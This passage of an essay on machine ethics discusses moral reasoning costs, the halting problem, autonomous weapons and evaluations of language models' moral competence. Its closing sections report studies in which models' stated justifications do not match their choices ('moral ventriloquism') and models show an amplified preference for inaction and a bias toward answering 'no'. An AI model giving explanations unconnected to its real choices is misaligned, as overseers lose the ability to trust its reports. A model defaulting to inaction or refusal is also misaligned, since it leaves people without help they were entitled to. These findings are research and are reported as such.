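He adds that learned systems handle even small changes of context badly. This is less true than when he wrote, since current models can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Their training data also includes a great deal of law, so they should have little difficulty with the accepted reading of "treacherously". But wider competence doesn't show that a system will apply the rule correctly in every case, and the case a weapon gets wrong might arise only once, in combat.

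### Seeing widely or looking far ahead

Even a machine that knows which facts matter may not have time to think them through. Kanwal and colleagues model such resource-bounded moral reasoning mathematically. In their model, a moral situation is a network of parties who affect one another, and a planner must decide how much of the network to represent and how far into the future to follow it.

- **Breadth**, *b*, is the number of parties the planner represents plus the number of interactions between them.
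- **Depth**, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it computes.

The cost of reasoning is then:

Cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ

Here α is the cost of representing each party or interaction, β is the cost of simulating it, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the cost rises with depth. With a fixed budget *B*, the furthest the planner can look ahead is:

*H* = (*B*/β*b* − α/β)^(1/*p*)

If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 121, a planner that represents 11 parties and interactions can look 10 steps ahead. If it represents 22, it can look only 4 steps ahead. Unless the budget grows, a planner that represents more parties and interactions can't look as far ahead.

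Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a platform that moderates content. Its network has five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. The five users and the six links between them give a breadth of 11. Polarisation spreads along the links. Sanctioning a user immediately lowers that user's polarisation and influence, but also causes resentment, which fades slowly and pushes polarisation back up. The platform can sanction nobody, the extremists, or the extremists and the connector.

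The score for each choice adds up the polarisation and disagreement at every step, with later steps counting less. All the scores are negative, and the one closest to zero is best:

| Steps computed | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

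A planner that looks 2 steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. But the connector has links to everyone, so the resentment gradually spreads through the whole network. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead counts enough of this backlash to leave the connector alone. Looking only 2 steps ahead makes the long-run result worse by about 0.32, or roughly 50% worse than it needed to be. Working through the equations shows that the ranking changes at the seventh step, so a planner that stopped at six would still choose wrongly and could not detect the mistake from its own figures.

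Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the planner saves effort by treating the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all three or none. That rules out the best choice, so the planner loses 0.32 however far ahead it looks.

The trade-off follows from the cost formula, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with. This doesn't show that real moral reasoning has these costs. They also assume that the planner knows exactly how the network behaves and has a true measure of everyone's welfare, which are large assumptions for a case that nobody foresaw. If the designers had never thought of resentment, the planner could look a thousand steps ahead and still miss the backlash. More computing power helps with consequences that are in the model, but it doesn't solve the frame problem, which concerns what the designers left out.

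The formula also underestimates the computation needed, because it leaves out the worst-case search through possible plans. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this search with a salad bar. Someone who likes both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may hate them together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

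Moor's hurricane relief system could have the same problem if helping one village changes what its neighbours need. A computer that checked a billion combinations of villages a second could get through every combination of 30 villages in about a second, but would need more than 36 years for 60. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers must often settle for an answer that is good enough. The conclusion is fair, but it hardly counts against machines in particular, because human relief workers don't compare every possible plan either.

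### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

The relief problem is solvable in principle, given enough time. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every instance of them, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always do this correctly. If somebody wrote a perfect checker, somebody else could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist.

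In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses this result to argue against machines that learn their moral principles from data. He imagines a drone on its way to destroy aircraft at a military base. After it has decided to strike, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone must now reconsider, but no checking machine could guarantee in advance that it will ever reach a new decision. If it goes on computing, it carries out the strike only because that was its last decision. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

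The conclusion doesn't follow from Turing's proof, which rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Engineers can still build a drone whose program is certain to finish. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. This weakens Passamonti's argument, because neural networks are the most common way for machines to learn from data. An AI agent may still run forever if it runs a network in a loop and the network's output determines when the loop stops. A fixed limit on the number of steps prevents this.

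The drone in Passamonti's story is dangerous mainly because its default is to strike. If its designers made the strike lapse unless the drone confirmed it in the last few seconds, a drone that never finished computing would abort the mission. A human operator could also let the strike go ahead by hesitating too long, since people sometimes freeze. Passamonti assumes that an operator would always decide, even if only to continue.

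*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a more careful argument. In its example, a villain who says she has reformed writes the software for a set of railway points. A robot must inspect the code and keep her in custody if and only if some input would send a train towards people working on the track. The robot has all the code and a right answer exists, but no program can find that answer in every such case.

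This remains true even if she truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could write it so that, given an input of *n* characters, it runs some other program for *n* steps and misdirects the train only if that program has finished by then. Every run is short, but to know whether any input leads to a crash, the robot must know whether the other program ever finishes, which is the halting problem again.

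A time limit would force the robot to answer without ensuring that the answer was right. When time runs out, the robot must either hold someone who may be innocent or release someone who may have planned a killing. Englert and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare and artificial. In practice, they recommend requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A similar rule would help the robot, because it could reject any software that came without a proof instead of trying to judge every possible program. It would also reject some harmless software whose developers couldn't prove it was safe.

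Melo and colleagues combine a guarantee that the system will halt with a filter. A "judge" function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system gives one that has already passed. They accept that halting makes a system's behaviour possible to check but doesn't ensure that it behaves well. A full check may still take too long, since an input of *L* bits has 2*ᴸ* possible values. They also accept that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

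A time limit with a safe default therefore answers Passamonti's argument when such a default exists. His drone probably has one, because it can wait, but either default may wrong somebody in the case of the robot at the railway.

### Stop, hand over or stay out?

The ethical governor holds fire by default, which suits a weapon used to attack but would be a poor default for the warship guns that Schraagen describes. These guns, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, are a last defence against incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched one on, it fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within preset limits, and that can include friendly aircraft. Holding fire when in doubt may let a missile kill the crew, but firing may kill a friendly pilot. The crew can supervise the gun and switch it off, but they may have only seconds to do so.

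Doing nothing is harmful when people already depend on the machine to act, as EthEl's patients do, or when they are in danger and nobody else can help in time. The length of the delay also matters, since waiting ten minutes may be harmless when waiting six hours is not.

Stopping can also create a new danger. Schraagen notes that self-driving cars may brake hard for pigeons, which human drivers know will usually move, and may then be hit from behind. A car waiting at a junction can safely stay where it is, but one on a motorway needs to get out of the traffic before stopping. Designers can work through many of these situations beforehand by asking what would happen to the people nearby if the machine stopped at that moment. The answers depend mostly on physical facts, so this is easier than foreseeing every moral problem that might make the machine stop.

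Handing the decision to a person works if somebody is available, has enough time and can quickly understand the situation. These conditions often hold for EthEl, because a doctor may have hours to respond to a missed dose. The self-driving car that injured Bob could not give its driver enough time to respond, at least by its manufacturer's standard.

The machine also has to detect when it needs help. Designers can make it more cautious, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people pass a sentry robot each day, and only one of them presents a case its designers didn't foresee. If the robot wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary cases, its overseer will get about 50 false alarms for each real one, and may well stop checking them closely.

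The remaining option is to keep machines out of such situations. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, thinks this is more responsible than trying to build ethical robots. She would keep robots out of situations that are ambiguous, depend on their social context and have no single correct answer. A robot that looks after children needs moral competence because it must decide when to praise them and when to stop them, whereas a cash machine only has to pay out the right amount. She says the same of robots that care for older people and of a robot bartender, which may have to decide whom to refuse.

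Wallach suggested that engineers would discover the limits of moral machines by testing them. Sharkey replies that developers are more interested in showing a system's strengths, and that many limits are obvious without a test. For example, nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to find out whether it harms them. This seems right about the nanny, but the limits of newer systems are often far from obvious. Part of Sharkey's case rested on how poorly the robots of 2017 understood language and social situations, and machines have since improved greatly at both.

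Sharkey's test is also hard to apply to whole jobs. Almost any work among people will sometimes produce an ambiguous case, so a strict version would exclude robots from nearly all of it, although she thinks robots can offer people things they would otherwise go without. It may be better to ask whether the robot could safely stop or hand over when one arises. A robot bartender that isn't sure whether a customer has had too much to drink can decline to serve and call the manager, with little harm to anyone. But a robot alone with a small child can't safely stop, and the parents may be an hour away.

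## Does a machine that follows moral rules make moral judgements?

A robot bartender that refuses to serve a drunk customer has done what a good human bartender would do, but many people would deny that it made a moral judgement. They may mean that the robot will make worse decisions than a person, because it can't tell when its rule shouldn't apply. They may mean that even a correct refusal has no moral worth, because the robot doesn't care what happens to the customer. Or they may mean that nobody could blame the robot if it served the customer and he crashed on the way home.

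Each of these complaints can be true without the others. A program might make better decisions than any bartender and still deserve no credit for them. A small child might act out of real kindness but choose badly, and be too young to blame.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good, in a sense that can't be reduced to anything else. By this definition, the ethical governor makes no moral judgements, because "forbidden" in its program means only that some stored condition is true. The definition doesn't settle whether that matters.

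The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that people should mind if a weapon follows moral rules without making moral judgements. They wanted objections to such weapons that better technology couldn't remove and that wouldn't apply equally to useful machines such as driverless cars. Their arguments apply directly to bounded morality because they concern weapons that make sophisticated decisions about targets but can't play chess or diagnose an illness.

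### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Their first argument is about codifiability, which means that moral judgement can be reduced to an exhaustive list of principles. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out the core of the argument in the first three steps below. The conclusion that the machine will go wrong also requires the last two.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
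2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. An agent without moral judgement will sometimes choose wrongly, even if it has all the facts and carries out its choices perfectly.
5. Therefore, an autonomous weapon will sometimes choose wrongly, however good its sensors and aim.

The first premise comes from traditional programming, in which a programmer gives a computer step-by-step instructions. The second comes mainly from the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 work on virtue. McDowell thought that a kind person sees what a situation calls for without working from a definition of kindness. He argued that for any code of conduct, however subtle, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

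Adding exceptions to a moral rule doesn't remove the need for judgement. "Keep your promises" needs an exception for emergencies, but someone then has to decide what counts as an emergency. A sick child surely does and a sick goldfish probably doesn't, unless the goldfish belongs to a child who has just lost her mother. Each exception contains a word that takes judgement to apply, and a definition of that word contains more such words.

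Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, go further than McDowell and hold that good moral judgement always responds to the particular case, without relying on general principles. Others, including W. D. Ross, accept principles but think that people need judgement to apply them.

Even if all five steps are correct, the machine may make better decisions than a person. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and practical ones, such as firing too late. They grant that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets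 and the machine 50.

McDowell was also writing about an adult's whole moral outlook, and a machine in a narrow domain needs only a small part of one. A rule for reminding patients to take their medicine doesn't need to cover goldfish. But uncodifiable cases can arise in a narrow domain too, as when the man with the injured child runs past the sentry. The argument includes no estimate of how often that will happen or how much damage it will do, which a hospital or an army would need to know.

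### Does the argument apply to machines that learn?

A machine that learns from cases may not need anyone to write moral judgement down. Philosophical Disquisitions raises this objection to the first premise, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* criticises Purves and colleagues for relying on an outdated picture of AI. A program that learns chess by trial and error comes to represent things like the safety of the king without being given a definition of safety.

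The Gradient describes a similar proposal by Noah Goodall for driverless cars. Engineers would train a neural network on recordings of crashes and near misses, along with simulated ones, and people would score the possible actions and results as morally better or worse. The same method could use recordings from battlefields. A sentry robot trained on them might learn to hold its fire when a man runs past with an injured child, even if no programmer had written a rule about children.

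Learning doesn't always avoid the problem. MedEthEx learned from examples, but it learned a rule with four clauses, which will fail in the same cases as the same rule written by a person. A neural network is different because its training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings that nobody can read as a list of principles.

A defender of the argument could reply that those settings are still a kind of code, since the network calculates its answers from them mechanically. The second premise would then have to mean that no computation could match good moral judgement. McDowell's observation gives little support to that, because he was describing what happens when people try to write codes. People also can't write down how they recognise faces, yet computers now recognise them well.

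Purves and colleagues also cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that any list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, without anyone listing it. This doesn't prove that they have good moral judgement, but it makes the stronger version of the premise harder to believe.

The first argument therefore does not prove that learning machines must go wrong. Testing is needed to find out whether they do, and there are reasons to worry about the results. As Schieman pointed out, the same examples can fit two different lessons. A network that learns from people's scores will also learn their mistakes.

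Learning can also make a machine's decisions harder to justify. The Andersons think that a machine which reaches correct verdicts but can't appeal to a principle to justify them lacks something essential to being an ethical agent. MedEthEx can cite its rule, but neural networks, the machines that best escape the first argument, have no such rule to cite.

### Machines with learned virtues

The philosopher Don Howard accepts this trade. His *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) bases its proposal on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences. Howard agrees with critics of Arkin's governor that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. In a shorter version, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (Dakota Digital Academy), he suggests keeping the rules but adding neural networks that acquire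 habits of moral response, much as children do through their upbringing. Wallach and Allen had already explored the idea in their book *Moral Machines*.

A stored rule might still forbid the sentry robot from firing at anyone who has surrendered. Learned habits would guide the choices the rules leave open, such as whether to give a running figure with a bundle a second warning, shine a searchlight or message the overseer. Trainers would correct the robot's responses to many such scenes and then test it on new ones.

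Arkin objects that a neural network is a black box. A robot controlled by one couldn't reconstruct a justification for its choice, which he considers a minimum requirement for a moral machine, and its operator couldn't reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they make up a rationalisation when asked to justify a choice. Researchers are developing ways to extract explanations from networks, and Howard asks why anyone should demand more of robots than of people.

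There are good reasons to demand more than a rationalisation from an armed robot. An army could copy one network into thousands of weapons, giving them all the same flaw, whereas one soldier's bad habit mostly stays with that soldier. And if the explanation had nothing to do with why the robot fired, engineers who relied on it would fix the wrong thing.

Others object that people don't agree on which morality a robot should learn. Howard welcomes some diversity. Health-care robots in Saudi Arabia might learn different habits from those in Europe or North America about touching patients or seeing them unveiled. He thinks weapons are an easier case, because Saudi Arabia and the United States have both ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. This is another version of the argument from narrow domains, and it has the same limit. Two countries can ratify the same rule on proportionality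 and still train their weapons with very different thresholds for civilian deaths.

The trained habits would not necessarily be virtues. Aristotle thought a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. He compared this to grammar, since someone can produce a correct sentence by luck or with someone's help without knowing the language. A well-trained robot might have something like a settled character, but Purves and colleagues would deny that it could choose anything for its own sake.

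### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Their second argument supposes that the machine always does the right thing. It draws on a distinction Immanuel Kant made in 1785. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. This shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, whereas one who is honest because honesty is right acts from duty. Both charge the same price, but Kant thought only the second shopkeeper's honesty had moral worth.

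In numbered steps, the argument about weapons is:

1. Anyone who decides in war whether a person lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must treat some fact as counting for or against the action, which takes a belief or a similar attitude.
3. Machines cannot have such attitudes.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon that decides whom to kill cannot act for the right reasons, even if it never chooses a wrong target.
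5. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

Purves and colleagues don't think this objection justifies an absolute ban. Other considerations could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with a story, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes and criticises in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A sociopath joins an army that is fighting a just war. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the hurt an act would cause as a reason against it. He obeys orders, attacks only combatants and respects proportionality. Purves and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about sending this man to war, and argue that readers should be equally uneasy about sending a machine.

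Some of that unease is about what the man might do next. An honest shopkeeper who cares only about profit may start cheating when cheating pays. Likewise, the ethical governor spared the soldiers at the funeral only because a cemetery was nearby. This is a good reason to ask why a machine makes the right choices, but the worry is that it will make worse decisions, and the argument already assumes that it won't.

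The remaining issue is moral worth. Purves and colleagues borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers. The gift is generous if the aim is to cheer her up and spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous, although the flowers are the same. Killing a legitimate target might likewise be a different act depending on whether the killer recognises its gravity.

But if a delivery robot brings the flowers, the gift is still generous because the sender meant to be kind, even though the robot has no motive. If an autonomous weapon is like that robot, its commander's reasons are the ones that matter. Dombrovszki makes a related point about the first premise: traditional just war theory requires right intention of leaders deciding whether to go to war, and only some versions extend this requirement to each soldier's every act. He thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their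 orders with the right intention.

Soldiers also act for bad reasons, such as hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Purves and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that armies can't screen out every sociopath, but failing to keep a few out is different from adopting a policy of deploying them in large numbers. This answer works only if having no moral reasons is about as bad as having evil ones, and people who would rather face an indifferent soldier than a hateful one may doubt that.

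The third premise is less secure than it was in 2015. Purves and colleagues considered two accounts of taking something as a reason. On one, the agent must have a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason, and on the other, the agent must find the consideration salient. They thought machines could do neither. A language model can now list the considerations for and against an action and change its recommendation when one of them changes. That might be a simple form of treating facts as reasons, or only an imitation of it. The answer depends on whether a machine can understand anything, which John Searle denied, and whether it needs feelings to understand harm.

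### Thermostats, landmines and guided missiles

The first premise of the second argument covers only decisions about life and death, so the argument can explain why nobody objects to thermostats, which don't act for the right reasons either. Driverless cars are harder to exclude because they may sometimes have to choose who gets hurt. Purves and colleagues answer that cars exist for peaceful purposes and will rarely face such choices, whereas weapons will face them all the time.

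Dombrovszki replies that killing combatants in a just war is legitimate, so the comparison should count only accidental civilian deaths, where the difference is small. This misses the point, because the first premise also requires the right reasons for killing a combatant. But he is right that we can't firmly distinguish cars from weapons by how often they make lethal choices. Purves and colleagues are not very troubled by this. They would set a high bar for any machine that makes morally serious decisions, and think it plausible that none could meet it.

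A landmine kills without reasons and without choosing anyone. Purves and colleagues accept that a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because it would choose whom to kill. They still think this mine would be an improvement, since it would spare civilians.

The source of the new objection is unclear. Suppose engineers fit an ordinary mine with a sensor that stops it from exploding under anyone who weighs less than 40 kg. The mine will kill fewer people, all of whom it would also have killed without the sensor. If the objection is that the sensor makes the mine choose its victims, it implies that sparing children gave the mine a moral defect it did not have before.

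A person picks a guided missile's target and the missile only steers, so the person's reasons are the ones that count. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the same is true of every autonomous weapon. On his view, such weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them and don't decide anything. When one kills, the people who chose what kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill.

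Heller points out that armed forces have long used weapons without knowing exactly what they would hit. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. The Cold War CAPTOR mine used sound to detect Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came close enough. In barrage fire, soldiers shoot into an area instead of aiming at anyone in particular. Few people objected that the user had no specific target in mind.

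Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that these weapons are poor comparisons because the systems that worry critics would identify targets by much broader criteria and with much more autonomy. They also think the objection holds whether or not a machine decides as a person does, because the machine still takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement.

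This is a better version of the second argument because it blames the people who stop judging rather than the machine. It also explains why the mine with the weight sensor seems harmless. The sensor didn't replace anyone's judgement, because nobody was judging who stepped on the old mine.

One test for any weapon is whether a person considered the kind of death it might cause beforehand and accepted it for good reasons. A torpedo that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of sea may well pass. In the simulated attack on the convoy, people had set the limit on civilian harm beforehand, but nobody had thought about the people in the taxi. A commander can think through more of the possible deaths when the mission is narrow and few kinds of people will be present. The objection is therefore weakest in the missions for which Arkin recommends bounded morality, and strongest when a machine has to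 weigh something that no person considered in advance.

This question doesn't sharply separate autonomous weapons from other weapons, and Jenkins and Purves, who helped develop the argument, have themselves doubted that there is a sharp boundary. In a response to Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*, they called his distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory, at least with regard to respect for the enemy. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine does the killing.

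### People who act from rules and habit

People don't make a moral judgement every time they act. A benefits clerk may apply the same table of incomes all day without thinking about fairness. Heller argues that very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, and that most just want to survive. If moral judgement requires such reflection, much of what soldiers and officials do involves no moral judgement either.

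Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires at a position without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill a person. This seems right, and it also applies to habits outside war. A nurse who washes her hands automatically could explain why she does it, and would leave the sink at once if a patient started choking. People who act from habit can usually still notice when the habit no longer fits the situation, even though they seldom use this ability.

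People need time to use their moral understanding. Schwarz and Renic describe a targeting system in which an official can approve up to 80 suggested targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The official understands what killing is and could in principle refuse, but has almost no time to find a reason to. In such a job, the human advantage over the machine may have no practical effect. Someone persuaded by the second argument should object to this arrangement nearly as much as to an autonomous weapon.

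### Can a machine be a moral agent if nobody can blame it?

The Andersons separate doing the right thing from being responsible for it. They accept that a machine would need intentions and free will before anyone could hold it morally responsible, and that it would be hard to show that a machine had either. But they argue that a machine could choose the correct action and justify it with an acceptable principle without having either. They also doubt that it needs emotions. Engineers might train it to take suffering into account without feeling any, and strong feelings can stop people from doing what is right.

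The Andersons' argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must be blameworthy before it can give sound advice. It is less successful as an answer to Kant. The Andersons appeal to his distinction when they compare a machine that follows an explicit principle to a person who acts from duty, but they leave out the free will that respects the moral law, which Kant also required for acting from duty.

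In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. On their account, an agent is anything that can interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt and adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They separate being accountable, which means being the source of the good or harm, from being responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, even if the dog is only playing a game. When an artificial agent causes harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without deciding whether it meant to.

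By this standard an ordinary landmine isn't a moral agent, because it can't adapt. A thermostat that learned a hospital ward's routine and could let a frail patient get dangerously cold might well be one. The definition is useful for deciding which machines need watching, but it answers the objection mainly by changing what "moral agent" means. Someone who thinks that killing requires the right reasons could accept that the thermostat is a moral agent in this sense and still object to the weapon.

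In practice, people do hold machines accountable, at least a little. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven objects to win. The researchers made sure that everyone found at least seven, but Robovie always insisted that the player had found only five. Afterwards, 65% of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. This shows how people react to a talking robot, but it doesn't show whether the robot, which the researchers were controlling from out of sight, deserved the blame.

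The Gradient proposes a way to make blame useful. Military robots would have moral abilities in one domain, but not full moral agency or the capacity for pain. When people criticise a robot's action, a state called "machine guilt" would make it revise how it represents similar situations. The robot would learn from this guilt, whereas Arkin's version only takes weapons away. Blame would then help correct mistakes, as it does among people, but blaming a robot couldn't get a bereaved family the apology they may want from somebody who understands what they have lost.

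A machine that could deserve blame in the full sense might be a worse weapon. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that such a machine would have to be able to reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable for an army to rely on. Dombrovszki similarly thinks that armies want a weapon without a moral sense because it will follow directions precisely, and he considers its likeness to a sociopath an advantage.

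For now, according to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2022), autonomous weapons can malfunction or make mistakes but can't commit war crimes, because people set their goals. Bellaby agrees that people remain responsible even when the weapon learns, since it is still bound by its programming. He sees this as an objection to using such weapons, because those people would have to answer for attacks they couldn't directly control or reasonably be expected to predict.

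## Can a machine understand harm?

Purves and colleagues thought a machine could never treat somebody's suffering as a reason to act. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a machine can understand harm, and people use "understand harm" to mean at least four different abilities. Suppose a program controls the heating in a block of flats for elderly tenants, and the owner tells it to cut the gas bill in January.

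- **Labelling** means classifying acts correctly. If someone asks whether it is wrong to cut off an old man's heating during a frost, the program answers yes.
- **Prediction** means explaining why something is harmful and working out the effects in new cases. The program infers that a tenant just home from hospital needs a warmer room, and that shutting off the gas during a leak protects everyone.
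- **Guidance** means that knowledge of harm controls what the program does. It saves gas in the empty flats and leaves the old man's radiator on, although nobody mentioned him.
- **Experience** means knowing what it is like to be cold from having been cold.

Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A landlord who grew up in a freezing house knows what cold is like and may still turn off the tenants' heating. Safe behaviour doesn't prove understanding either, since a thermostat with a minimum setting protects the tenants without any knowledge of them.

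### Delphi and the limits of labelling

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that judged short descriptions of acts. They had trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. The Andersons had given MedEthEx four cases about one dilemma, but anyone could ask Delphi about any subject.

When people checked Delphi's answers to test questions, they approved of about 92%. Delphi could also take some account of context, judging that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was okay, and that killing one to please your child was wrong. But soon after its release, users found that it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy".

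A likely explanation is that most acts that made people happy in the training examples were harmless, so those words pushed the answer towards approval. If Delphi had worked out what genocide does to people, it would have had to conclude that not everybody could be happy. The 92% was therefore good evidence that Delphi could label questions like those in its training data, but weak evidence that it could predict what an act would do to people.

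Current models rarely make such crude mistakes. They can also explain their verdicts, which Delphi was not built to do, but a good explanation could also be an imitation of the many in their training data.

### Telling competence from imitation

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues proposed a road-map for distinguishing moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their main worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties they raise. Moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, mixed with irrelevant ones, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of holding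 one.

The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from what they say. A slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker is ignorant of grammar. With language models, by contrast, the usual danger is that a good answer hides a lack of knowledge.

One way to look for imitation is to change a case so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Suppose a model advises a pharmacist not to give a patient twice the usual number of tablets. It may have worked out the danger, or it may only have linked "twice the usual number" with warnings about overdoses. If the tablets are half the normal strength, the patient needs twice as many, and a model that still advises against it was probably relying on the link. Changing the colour of the tablets should not change the model's advice.

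Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complained that most tests hand the model a tidy scenario with its moral features on display and then grade only the verdict. They graded five things instead:

- identifying the morally relevant features
- weighting their importance
- attaching moral reasons to them
- combining them into a coherent judgement
- recognising when information is missing

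On standard scenarios, the six models tested generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people.

Two papers from the summer of 2026 are more optimistic. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and asked eight models to pick out the relevant features. The noise changed how many features the models listed but affected the meaning of the lists much less. A model might list "privacy" and "consent" separately in one answer and combine them in the next. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked frontier models to write marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, and compared these with schemes people had written. The models' schemes included 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones.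 The paper argues that earlier researchers had overstated the models' weakness, partly because open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model can say about a case.

These results support labelling and a good part of prediction. The frame problem makes it hard to program a machine to pick out the facts that matter, and the 2026 models seem to have a lot of this skill. But the overlap doesn't show whether the missing 11% to 17% was trivial or decisive. In the sentry example, a list could include the closed strip, the warning and the man's failure to stop, and still omit the injured child. The results also leave guidance open, because the models were asked for a moral analysis. A model that lists the old man's health in such an analysis may not consider it when someone asks about gas bills.

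### When the reasons and the choice come apart

Models' explanations can be a poor guide to their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to reasoning from universal principles. Most adults reason at the middle stages. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two, regardless of their size, design or prompt, and this varied little between dilemmas.

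The high scores are suspicious because a model could learn to write like a philosopher without reasoning like one, which the paper calls "moral ventriloquism". In some models, the stated justification also didn't match the chosen action. The paper proposes a better test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the grandest-sounding answer goes with the wrong action. A model whose justification determines its choice should pass both dilemmas in a pair.

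The wording of a question can also influence a verdict more than it should. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to the same 22 dilemmas. The models responded sometimes as advisers and sometimes as research participants.

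In social dilemmas, where one person's interests conflict with the group's, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found this again in a second study with 490 people. They also found that, unlike the people, all the models except GPT-4o were biased toward answering "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" recommended the opposite action.

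Suppose a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague who drinks on duty. If a model answers "no", it is advising her to stay silent. If she asks instead whether she should keep quiet, the same answer means she should report him. The danger to her colleague and his patients is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the advice changed.

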